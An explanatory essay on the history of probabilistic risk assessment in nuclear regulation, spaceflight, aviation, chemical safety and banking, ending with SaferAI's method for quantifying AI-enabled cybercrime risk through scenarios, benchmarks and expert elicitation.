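PRA can now have a much larger role for reactors not yet built. On 25 March 2026 the NRC issued new licensing rules, called Part 53. According to NRC (2026), these are the first new regulations for the initial licensing of reactors since 1989. They took effect on 29 April, according to *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a guide by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Part 53 is optional, so a developer can still apply under Part 50, which dates from 1956, or Part 52, which dates from 1989.

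The older rules assume a water-cooled reactor, so developers of other designs have to ask for exemptions. Part 53 applies to any type of reactor, so it cannot depend on a fixed list of accidents for one type. According to the NRC's guide, *Part 53*, applicants assess the risks of their design with a PRA, another systematic method or a mixture of the two. The rules also drop the single-failure criterion, which requires designers to assume that a component fails, however unlikely or unimportant the failure. Applicants must still consider defence in depth.

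Part 53 also took a long time. The NRC first gave notice of a rule for all reactor types in 2006, and in 2019 Congress ordered it to write one. The NRC held its first public meetings on the text in 2020 and published a proposed version in October 2024. It still finished before the deadline, which Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) gives as the end of 2027.

A larger change may follow. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations and to concentrate its safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The agency responded with a 553-page proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which Patel reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* at the beginning of July 2026. Under the proposal, draft guidance would classify events as design-basis or beyond-design-basis mainly by how often they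 are likely to begin. This would set a numerical threshold for "credible", which AEC engineers had defined by judgement. Operators could also cite a small enough change in core damage frequency as evidence that they may alter a plant without the NRC's prior approval, an argument the agency ruled out in 1999.

The NRC is also reducing outside review. In November 2026 it announced a rule that limits the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to reviewing novel designs and other issues with a significant bearing on safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Members of this committee asked for stronger containments in 1966, and its consultants challenged GE's figure for failed shutdowns.

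## How spaceflight, aviation, chemicals and finance adopted risk numbers

NASA stopped calculating accident probabilities in the 1960s, just as American nuclear regulators were starting to want them. It resumed in earnest only after losing the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Aviation regulators, chemical-safety officials and banks adopted risk numbers at other times and for other reasons.

### NASA's retreat from probabilities

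Early in the Apollo programme, NASA's analysts calculated a less than 5 per cent chance that a crew would reach the Moon and return safely, according to Jones in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The agency's administrator feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the work. In its guide to probabilistic risk assessment, NASA calls the early results "disappointingly low (and suspect)" and admits that they discouraged it from using the method for about two decades.

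The results were suspect because the analysts had entered a deliberately pessimistic failure rate for each subsystem instead of a best estimate with a range of uncertainty around it, as Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) explain in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*. The errors compound across subsystems. Suppose a mission needs 100 subsystems to work, and each really has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance of success is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent. If a cautious analyst enters a 3 per cent chance of failure for each one, the calculated chance of success falls to 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

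Apollo crews later landed on the Moon in six out of seven attempts. If each attempt had only a 5 per cent chance of success, the odds of six or more landings would have been about one in ten million. NASA made its spacecraft safer after a fire killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, but no plausible improvement could explain so large a difference. NASA was right to reject the 5 per cent estimate but had less reason to reject the method, since better inputs would have fixed the problem.

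For the Shuttle, NASA relied mainly on failure modes and effects analysis. Engineers wrote down how each part could fail and what would follow. If the worst result was the loss of the crew or the vehicle, the part went on a critical items list, and managers had to sign a waiver before the Shuttle could fly with it. The list had 2,369 entries before the *Challenger* accident and 4,686 after NASA reviewed it. The list did not rank entries by likelihood, so a part that might fail once in a hundred flights had the same formal status as one that might fail once in a million.

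### The Shuttle estimates

NASA could not avoid probabilities altogether, because it planned to use the Shuttle to launch Galileo, a planetary probe that carried plutonium. According to Jones, the analysts NASA commissioned to study the risk found that solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA chose to assume 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000. Air Force reviewers found no quantitative justification for this and estimated about 1 in 100 from the record. NASA's Johnson Space Center then did its own analysis and estimated the booster's chance of failing at 1 in 100,000.

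On 28 January 1986 an O-ring, a rubber seal in a booster joint, let hot gas escape, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch with seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated. Working engineers told him that the chance of losing a Shuttle was roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, pointed out, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. (NASA seems to have had more than one official figure. Its director of Shuttle operations later gave the estimate before the accident as 1 in 10,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*.)

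Feynman checked the managers' figure against the record. Of nearly 2,900 flights by solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early flights of new designs gave perhaps 1 in 50, and he thought special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. The Shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. He made a similar estimate for the main engines, which had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three times in the second half of that time. Feynman guessed that there would be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, equivalent to 500 missions for a single engine, and so put the chance at about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The manufacturer's engineers had estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers 1 in 300 and NASA's managers 1 in 100,000.

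The verbal reasoning was no better than the managers' number. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a third of an O-ring's radius. Tests showed that a ring failed only when the cut was three times as deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. Feynman compared the argument to finding a crack a third of the way through a bridge beam and concluding that the bridge was three times as strong as it needed to be. The 24 successful flights were also weak evidence of safety, because a run of that length is consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a loss rate as high as 1 in 9.

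*Challenger* is weaker evidence for using numbers over words than it first appears. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 wasn't based on a fault tree or failure data, and the engineers who said 1 in 100 were also using judgement. But the engineers worked more closely with the hardware and had less to lose from a high estimate.

### What PRA found, and what it missed

After the accident, a National Research Council committee audited NASA's safety process. It found that managers accepted risks on "qualitative rationales" even where they had useful test data, and that these rationales tended to be aimed at proving a design safe. The committee recommended PRA, but didn't want numbers to replace sound engineering judgement. NASA's managers resisted at first because of the cost, and because many of them thought probabilities based partly on expert opinion were too subjective. They had to pay for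 a study anyway for the Galileo launch.

The first PRA trials revealed shortcomings in the critical items list. Engineers had identified 313 ways in which the Shuttle's auxiliary power units could fail and put 106 of them on the list. Apostolakis (2003) reports in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* that the PRA found that 20 scenarios made up 99 per cent of the risk from these units, and two of the 20 were not on the list. The PRA also showed that adding a backup unit could increase the danger, because each unit might leak hydrazine, a fuel that can catch fire or explode.

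The estimates for the whole vehicle moved around over the years.

| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before *Challenger* | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers, before *Challenger* | About 1 in 100 |
| Galileo study, after *Challenger* | 1 in 78 |
| First study of all flight phases, 1995 | 1 in 131 (90% range: 1 in 230 to 1 in 76) |
| Limited update, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
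| Hindsight, first flight | 1 in 12, or 1 in 9 |
| Hindsight, just before *Challenger* | 1 in 10 |
| Actual losses, 1981 to 2011 | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |

The hindsight figures come from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which applied NASA's latest PRA model, including everything the agency had learned in 30 years of flying, to the Shuttle as it had been at each stage. Published accounts differ slightly. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives 1 in 12 for the first flight, while a newspaper report carried by collectSPACE gave 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. By either account, even the engineers had been about ten times too optimistic. At the newspaper's rates, NASA had a 7 per cent chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. NASA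 may have been lucky, or the model may slightly overstate the likelihood of the accidents that happened because the people who built it knew about them.

Benjamin and colleagues also asked what a careful PRA would have shown in January 1986, without knowledge of the two accidents to come. They concluded that the true risk was about five times what the analysts would have calculated, which implies that a PRA would have put it at around 1 in 50. Jones argues that giving up risk analysis after Apollo was the fundamental cause of the disaster, and is probably right that early estimates would have drawn attention to a design with no escape system and a crew compartment beside the rockets. But a PRA would have missed most of the danger, and NASA had already shown with the booster data that it would overrule a figure it disliked. Still, managers who believed a figure of 1 in 50 would have found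 it hard to treat launches as routine.

The second accident followed a similar pattern. In the early 1990s analysts attributed about a tenth of the Shuttle's total risk to its heat-shield tiles. They noted that foam breaking off the external fuel tank could hit the tiles, and that different NASA centres managed the two systems. A 1998 update gave the decade's lowest risk estimate, 1 in 234. Late that year NASA changed how it applied the foam, to comply with a federal directive on Freon, and far more debris began to strike the vehicle. In the hindsight model, this raised the risk by about 80 per cent. In 2003 foam from the tank broke open the leading edge of *Columbia*'s wing, and the Shuttle broke up on re-entry, killing its crew of seven. Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps, mostly after accidents had revealed its main causes, and hardly fell at all over the first 25 flights.

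Apostolakis, a defender of PRA writing in the year of the *Columbia* accident, thought critics were wrong to dwell on whether NASA had got the number right. He thought it mattered more that NASA had done "very little, if anything" with its numbers. The agency had no rule about what level of risk was acceptable. It now sets limits in advance. For the capsules that Boeing and SpaceX built to carry crews to the space station, the limit was a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew. NASA documented that Boeing had met its requirement by August 2019, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. Boeing's capsule first flew that December, without a crew, and a software timing error kept it from reaching the station. In 2024 thruster failures led NASA to bring the first crew of Boeing's capsule home in a SpaceX capsule.

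These events illustrate a known weakness of PRAs, though they don't disprove a figure of 1 in 270. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* explains that new rockets fail more often than PRAs predict because the models usually describe a mature vehicle, after testing and early flights have exposed the worst faults. NASA's limits also depend on what engineers can achieve. For the first two Artemis Moon landings, the agency accepts a 1 in 30 chance of losing the crew, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA inspector general assesses agency’s management of moon lander risk*.

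### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft regulators adopted a numerical risk target without a disaster forcing them to. They had long judged aircraft systems by asking whether any single failure could bring the aircraft down. This became harder as automatic landing and other electronics took over more of the flying, and as systems came to depend on one another. In 1970 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing be "extremely improbable". In 1982 its guidance quantified this as about one in a billion per flight hour.

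European guidance on the equivalent rule, AMC 25.1309, explains where the number came from. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse. They could not check an aircraft's total until someone had analysed every system, so they divided the allowed total in advance, assuming that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions.

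```
All serious accidents                   1 per million hours      10⁻⁶
Share caused by systems (× 1/10)        1 per 10 million hours   10⁻⁷
Limit for each condition (÷ 100)        1 per billion hours      10⁻⁹
```

The guidance describes the figure of 100 as arbitrary. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would reach three times the intended total. Test flights cannot confirm the limit, because 95 per cent confidence would take three billion hours without a failure. Engineers therefore have to show compliance by analysis, using fault trees and component data. Europe also kept a deterministic rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

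The limits are looser for less serious failures. The guidance allows a "hazardous" condition, which could kill a few of the people aboard, once in 10 million hours, and a "major" one, which adds to the crew's workload and discomfort, once in 100,000. An engineer therefore has to judge how serious a failure would be before knowing which limit applies, and Boeing misjudged this for the 737 MAX.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push it back down. In its safety assessment, Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem quickly. The permitted probability of a "major" failure was ten thousand times higher than that of a catastrophic one, and the rating let Boeing rely on a single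 sensor to measure the angle of the wing to the airflow. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, leading to crashes that killed 346 people in total.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the movement of the tail, but not to the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Investigators for the House of Representatives later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Nobody had applied the one-in-a-billion limit to MCAS, so the limit did not fail in the usual sense. Fifteen years before the first crash, Apostolakis had listed software and pilots' mistakes during an emergency among the things that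 risk models handled badly. He thought engineers should control software faults through extensive testing and diverse systems. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once each time it is triggered.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA did use probabilities, estimating that an unrepaired fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months after the estimate.

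### Chemical plants and oil platforms

British factory inspectors relied on engineering codes and experience until an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. The accident made officials look harder at places where several dangerous plants stood close together, such as Canvey Island in the Thames estuary. About 33,000 people lived there, near oil refineries and large stores of liquefied gas and ammonia, and planners had to decide whether to allow another refinery. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) asked the Atomic Energy Authority's risk analysts for help, and in 1978 it published estimates of how often accidents in the area would kill various numbers of people.

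The HSE used the result to ask the companies for specific improvements, and a second report in 1981 gave much lower risks. Part of the fall came from changes to the plants and part from less pessimistic calculations, so the difference between the two totals does not measure how much safer the island had become. The study was useful in practice because it showed which tanks and pipelines contributed most to the risk. Apostolakis describes a later case with a clearer benefit, at the American army's chemical weapons incinerator in Tooele, Utah. While the plant was still under construction, analysts found that vapour could build up and ignite in a furnace airlock. This was the largest risk to workers, and the builders added a vent.

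The Dutch government went further and turned the estimate into a limit. In the 1980s it decided that a hazardous plant should add no more than one in a million a year to the risk of death for anyone living nearby. It started from the death rate of children aged about 10 to 14, which is the lowest of any age group at roughly 1 in 10,000 a year, and set the limit at 1 per cent of that. The American nuclear safety goal uses a smaller fraction of a larger risk and happens to give almost the same figure, 1 in 1.6 million.

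Dutch planners draw the limit on a map by calculating the risk to an imaginary person who stays at one spot all year without protection, then joining the points where that risk equals one in a million. New homes have to be built outside the line. The government made the limit legally binding in 2004, four years after a fireworks store exploded in Enschede and killed 23 people. Modelling choices matter more when the line is binding, because a different assumption about gas clouds can move it across a housing estate. Teams assessing the same chemical plant have also reached very different answers. The government therefore told analysts to use one program, Safeti-NL. This makes the results consistent, but any error in the program now affects every map.

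Britain relied less on numbers in its approach to offshore safety. On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump, not knowing that a colleague had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded. The fire then burst pipelines carrying gas from other platforms, and 167 people died. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform against detailed rules, but nobody had required the operator to work out how one fire could destroy the whole installation. The department also promoted oil production, much as the American Atomic Energy Commission had once both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

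Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, reported in 1990 and recommended a different system, which became law in 1992. Each operator had to submit a safety case, a structured argument that it had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable. An operator may refuse a further precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Cullen did want some probabilities, for instance to show that a refuge on the platform would survive a fire long enough for people to escape. These were evidence within the safety case, and no single figure for the platform decided whether it could operate. Norway's regulator, by contrast, had set a numerical threshold in 1981, telling designers that they could leave a type of accident out of the design only if its probability was below about 1 in 10,000 a year.

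No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since. The safety case may deserve some of the credit, but there had been no such disaster before Piper Alpha either, so we can't tell from the record. In the United States, the offshore regulator later turned to PRA. According to NASA (2016), it hired the Johnson Space Center to write a guide to the method for oil and gas companies. The centre, which had once put the Shuttle booster's chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, included worked examples such as the blowout preventer, the set of valves that is supposed to seal a well in an emergency.

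### Value at risk

Banks traditionally controlled the risk of trading with limits on the size of each position, and from 1988 international rules required them to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by broad type. Neither method could add up the risk of thousands of positions in shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives that partly offset one another. After the stock market crash of 1987, banks developed a single measure, value at risk (VaR), and J.P. Morgan published its method in 1994. VaR is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank holds $100 million of assets whose value typically moves by 1 per cent a day (one standard deviation), and the movements follow a bell curve, then its one-day VaR at 99 per cent confidence is

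2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million.

The bank should lose more than its one-day 99% value at risk (VaR) on about one trading day in 100, or two or three times a year. VaR does not measure how much more. The loss on one of those days could be $3 million or $50 million.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulators, allowed banks to use their own value-at-risk (VaR) models to calculate how much capital they needed to cover trading losses. The banks had to use 99 per cent confidence over ten days and multiply the result by at least three. They had far more data than any reactor designer or rocket engineer, because markets produce new prices every day. But a bank could base its model on as little as one year of prices, and the years before 2007 were calm.

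When American house prices fell, the models failed. David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said in August 2007 that the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. On a bell curve, a fall of that size should happen less than once in 10¹³⁷ days. Such a number, like General Electric's 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for a failed reactor shutdown, can only reasonably mean that the model is wrong. The Swiss bank UBS, which lost $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007, explained part of its failure in a report to shareholders. It had bought protection against the first few per cent of losses on some top-rated mortgage securities. Price history suggested that this was enough, so its risk reports showed no VaR on those positions.

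Mortgages in different cities had seemed close to independent, but a national fall in house prices hit them together, in effect a common-cause failure. Traders also reacted to the models. When losses pushed up VaR at many banks at once, the banks all tried to sell the same assets, and prices fell further. PRA for machinery has no equivalent feedback problem, because estimating a pump's failure rate doesn't make the pump fail more often.

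The Basel Committee continued to rely on models. In 2009 it made banks add a second VaR calculated from a period of crisis, and in 2016 it decided to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5 per cent of days. It also added a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3 per cent of a bank's total exposure, regardless of its model results.

### Which causes recur

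| Industry | Accident or crisis | Law or regulator | Cost of over-design | Available data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceflight | *Challenger*, 1986 | Approval to launch plutonium | Too many critical items to fix them all | Many component tests, few flights |
| Aviation | None in particular | FAA rule, 1970, and guidance, 1982 | Lesser failures could have looser limits | A long accident record |
| Chemical plants | Flixborough, 1974; Enschede, 2000 | Planning decisions; Dutch limit | Scarce land around plants | Records of leaks, few disasters |
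| British offshore oil | Piper Alpha, 1988 | Safety case law, 1992 | Operators could refuse disproportionate costs | Records of leaks, few disasters |
| Finance | Crash of 1987 | Basel rules, 1996 | Models could reduce required capital | Daily prices, few crises |

A government or regulator was involved in every case, and usually got the numbers used in decisions. NASA had estimates for years and did little with them. Accidents were the next most common factor, though no single accident prompted aviation to adopt numbers, and Piper Alpha led mainly to written arguments rather than more numbers. The available data affected how industries estimated risk more than when they started. Aviation had had enough accidents to derive its limit from its accident record, while the others had plenty of data on small failures but little on the disasters they were trying to prevent.

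Most of these industries kept fixed rules alongside the probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) found the same mixture in all five sectors it compared, including nuclear power, aviation and finance.

The cost of over-design had the most uneven effect across industries. Apostolakis observed that engineers usually trust a risk model first when it reveals a new danger, and only much later when its results support relaxing a requirement. The American nuclear industry took about 25 years to accept models for that second purpose. Banks could use them that way from the outset, because the 1996 rules let them hold less capital if their own models showed less risk.

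## The case for putting numbers on AI risk, and how it is done

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test what a model can do, compare the result with a capability threshold (a described level of ability), and promise extra safeguards for any model that reaches it. They mostly do not estimate how much harm their systems are likely to do. SaferAI, a French non-profit, wants them to estimate this harm, as the nuclear and aviation industries came to do. In December 2025 its researchers published a method for this and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

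### The objection to capability thresholds

A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds when it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat. SaferAI objects that people can interpret a word like "meaningful" differently, and that a company can reinterpret it when the threshold becomes inconvenient.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object more fundamentally that the thresholds measure ability rather than harm. If a model can write malicious software, the damage depends on how many criminals use it, whether a lack of software was what held them back, and how well their victims defend themselves. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a capability test measures the hazard but not the safeguards. A company that adds safeguards after such a test can't tell how much risk they removed or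 whether they were enough. Testing abilities one at a time also misses combinations that may make an attack possible even though each ability looks harmless separately.

Some laws already define AI risk by how much harm could result. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). Testing a model's abilities cannot on its own show whether the model poses such a risk. The European Union's Code of Practice asks AI companies for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term.

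The complaint about wording is weaker than the one about harm, because a company could define a threshold as solving 80 per cent of the tasks on a named test. That would be harder to reinterpret than a damage estimate built from dozens of judgements. The objection about harm is difficult to answer, but a company can test a model's ability before releasing it, while most of the harm appears afterwards. SaferAI's own method starts from tests of ability for that reason.

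### What the numbers are supposed to add

Paté-Cornell's complaint that verbal ratings mix facts with preferences applies to AI. Imagine two executives who both expect a model to add $50 million a year to cybercrime losses. One calls the risk "moderate" because the model will earn far more than that, and the other calls it "high" because she thinks no company should add to crime at all. Someone who saw only their ratings might think they disagreed about the facts. Paté-Cornell wants analysts to report the chances of losses of different sizes without regard to what the decision-maker would like to hear. The decision-maker's attitude to risk should affect only the choice that follows.

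She also warns that expert opinions carry people's "feelings, fears, and wishes". Before the 2010 blowout at BP's well in the Gulf of Mexico, the crew ignored several near misses and hoped that the well, which had not yet failed, would hold on their watch. Numerical estimates can also reflect wishes, as the NASA managers' figure for the Shuttle did. But Feynman could check that figure against the record of rocket launches, which he could not have done had they said only "very unlikely".

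SaferAI's researchers expect other benefits too. People who make an estimate have to write down their assumptions, so outsiders can check them. Estimates also let a regulator set a limit on harm, much as aviation regulators limit catastrophic failures. Murray and his co-authors want to be able to say, for instance, that if a model scores above a certain mark, they are 90 per cent confident that the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. A regulator could compare that figure with its limit.

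Finally, calculating risk may reveal dangers that nobody had ranked highly, even if the total risk estimate is wrong. SaferAI cites the precedent of the Reactor Safety Study, which warned about small leaks and human error.

Some of these benefits don't require probabilities. Murray and colleagues say that working out the scenarios is valuable in itself, and Jackson and colleagues, several of them from SaferAI, agree. An analyst who traces the path from an AI model to a victim has to state assumptions, and may notice a step that every attack depends on. People need numbers when they have to compare two risks, judge whether a safeguard does enough, or enforce a limit.

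### Choosing scenarios and breaking them into factors

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the six-step method to cyberattacks, where there is a long record of past crimes to draw on.

The researchers started by choosing scenarios. They described each attack by who carries it out, whom it hits and how it works, and went through the possible combinations with four cybersecurity experts. They dropped combinations that were unrealistic, such as hobbyists sabotaging a power grid, and those that closely resembled others. They also dropped any in which they expected AI to make little difference, which left nine scenarios.

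| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur criminal | Small or medium-sized firm | Deceptive emails and invoice fraud |
| One to three criminals | Organisation with sensitive data | Data theft and extortion |
| One to three criminals | Small or medium-sized firm | Stealing access and selling it to other criminals |
| Professional criminal group | Bank or online business | Overloading a service until it fails |
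| Professional criminal group | Small or medium-sized firm | Ransomware |
| Professional criminal group | Large firm | Ransomware |
| Highly capable state unit | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| Highly capable state unit | Large electricity company | Sabotage |
| A leading state's top unit | Defence contractor | Espionage |

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help the attacker, so a finding that AI raises the risk in most of them is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole.

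In the second step they broke each scenario into four factors:

annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Separating the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes shows whether AI would bring in new criminals or lead existing ones to attack more often. The researchers then divided an attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods by 14 objectives. An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the stage probabilities, as along a path through an event tree. The experts estimate each probability assuming that the previous stage has succeeded.

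The researchers considered using an attack tree, a more detailed diagram that is the security equivalent of a fault tree. They rejected it because no single computer network is typical of all victims and there is little data on particular networks. A drawback of the simpler model is that attackers may have to repeat a stage several times in one attack, and an expert has to combine all those attempts in their head to give one probability.

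### Setting the baseline

The third step is to estimate the risk without AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, the researchers assumed ten criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4 per cent chance of success and doing about $0.8 million of damage each time:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

They took their inputs from security companies, police and news reports, and an outside expert reviewed each model. The data are poor. Criminals do not publish their failures, victims often hide attacks, and the sources disagree. One company's figure for the average ransom was about four times another's.

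The ransom estimate is a good example of an assumption that outsiders can check and change to see how much it affects the result. The damage from each successful attack includes $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom. The ransom figure assumes that 30 per cent of victims pay an average of $550,000. But the survey behind it, by the security company Sophos, gave an average payment of only $106,000 for firms of this size. The researchers apparently took this to be a median and multiplied it by about five, the ratio of the mean ransom demand to the median in an earlier survey. If $106,000 was already a mean, the ransom part falls to about $32,000 and the total damage by about a sixth.

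The researchers also checked whether the result was plausible. It implies that each group of ten criminals collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or roughly $600 million for the estimated 3,000 people in the business. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in ransoms worldwide in 2024. So the estimate has the right order of magnitude, at least for ransoms, which make up only about a fifth of the damage.

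### Choosing indicators

For the fourth step, the researchers needed indicators, things they could measure that should rise or fall with the risk. They looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, and kept two. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to report. It had no reliable difficulty ranking, so the researchers made one with the help of language models.

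They then tied each factor to one of the two benchmarks. The fit was good for some technical stages and poor elsewhere. They tied ransom negotiation to Cybench, which includes encryption puzzles, and admitted that neither benchmark was ideal.

The researchers also had to turn a model's score into a single level of difficulty. The best BountyBench entrant they knew of, an OpenAI system, had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. It had actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones. The rule is simple to apply, but this mismatch shows that a benchmark score describes what a model can do only loosely.

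### Asking the experts

The fifth step is to estimate uplift, the increase in risk due to AI. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The study covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. In a typical question, the experts estimated the chance that the attackers would complete a given stage if they had an AI able to solve every task up to a certain difficulty. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the truth lay between those values, and their reasons.

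After the first round, the experts met online to compare their reasons in a discussion led by superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The experts then made new estimates separately. The exercise cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

Some of the arguments about the number of attackers were about what limits crime. Several experts thought that technical skill was not the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang. One gang had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, which AI does not help them pay. Other experts expected newcomers to work without a gang, but their opponents doubted this because victims pay only criminals with a reputation.

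The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because probabilities, unlike numbers of attacks, can't exceed 1. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, as they should if they recognized their own uncertainty. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another and averaged 0.38, so some were probably overconfident. The check can't show who was right, because all nine experts might have been wrong.

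At $10,000 a scenario, quantifying all nine would have cost about $90,000. That is a very small sum for a leading AI company, so the common objection that quantifying risk costs too much is weak here. The bigger obstacle is the shortage of people who understand both AI and cybercrime and have weeks to spare.

### Adding up the estimates

In the sixth step, a computer fits a distribution to each expert's low, middle and high values and combines the factors by Monte Carlo sampling, as in a PRA. Each draw uses the answers of a single expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very high totals. The resulting range of possible annual damage reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. The researchers arrange the factors in a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows showing how the quantities depend on each other, so a user can change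 the AI's benchmark score and see how the estimated damage changes.

The following example uses the published baseline for ransomware but divides the 6.4 per cent chance of success into four invented stages. The figures for attacks that use AI are also invented. The damage per successful attack stays the same because several of the experts thought that a ransom depends mainly on what the victim can afford.

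| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 15 | × 1.5 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 250 | × 1.25 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.4 | 0.5 | × 1.25 |
| Chance of gaining control | 0.4 | 0.64 | × 1.6 |
| Chance of spreading | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Chance of doing damage | 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.8 million | none |
| **Annual damage** | **$102 million** | **$384 million** | **× 3.75** |

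The chance of success doubles, from 0.064 to 0.128. No single factor even doubles, but the annual damage nearly quadruples because the increases multiply.

SaferAI's researchers use logarithms to find out where attacks fail most often, because logarithms turn the product of the stages' probabilities into a sum. If a stage succeeds with probability p, they calculate −ln(p) and divide it by the total for all stages. Without AI, the four stages give 0.92 + 0.92 + 0.69 + 0.22 = 2.75, so getting in accounts for 0.92 ÷ 2.75, or 33 per cent, of the difficulty.

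| Stage | Share of difficulty without AI | Share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 33% | 34% |
| Gaining control | 33% | 22% |
| Spreading | 25% | 34% |
| Doing damage | 8% | 11% |

The chance of spreading hasn't changed, but its share has risen because the attack has become easier overall. The shares are a guide to how much further AI could help at each stage. A stage that works 80 per cent of the time can improve only by a factor of 1.25, while one that works 40 per cent of the time can improve by a factor of 2.5. The shares are less useful for deciding where defenders should spend money. If the stages' success rates are simply multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the expected damage, so the best stage to target is the one whose success rate is cheapest to halve.

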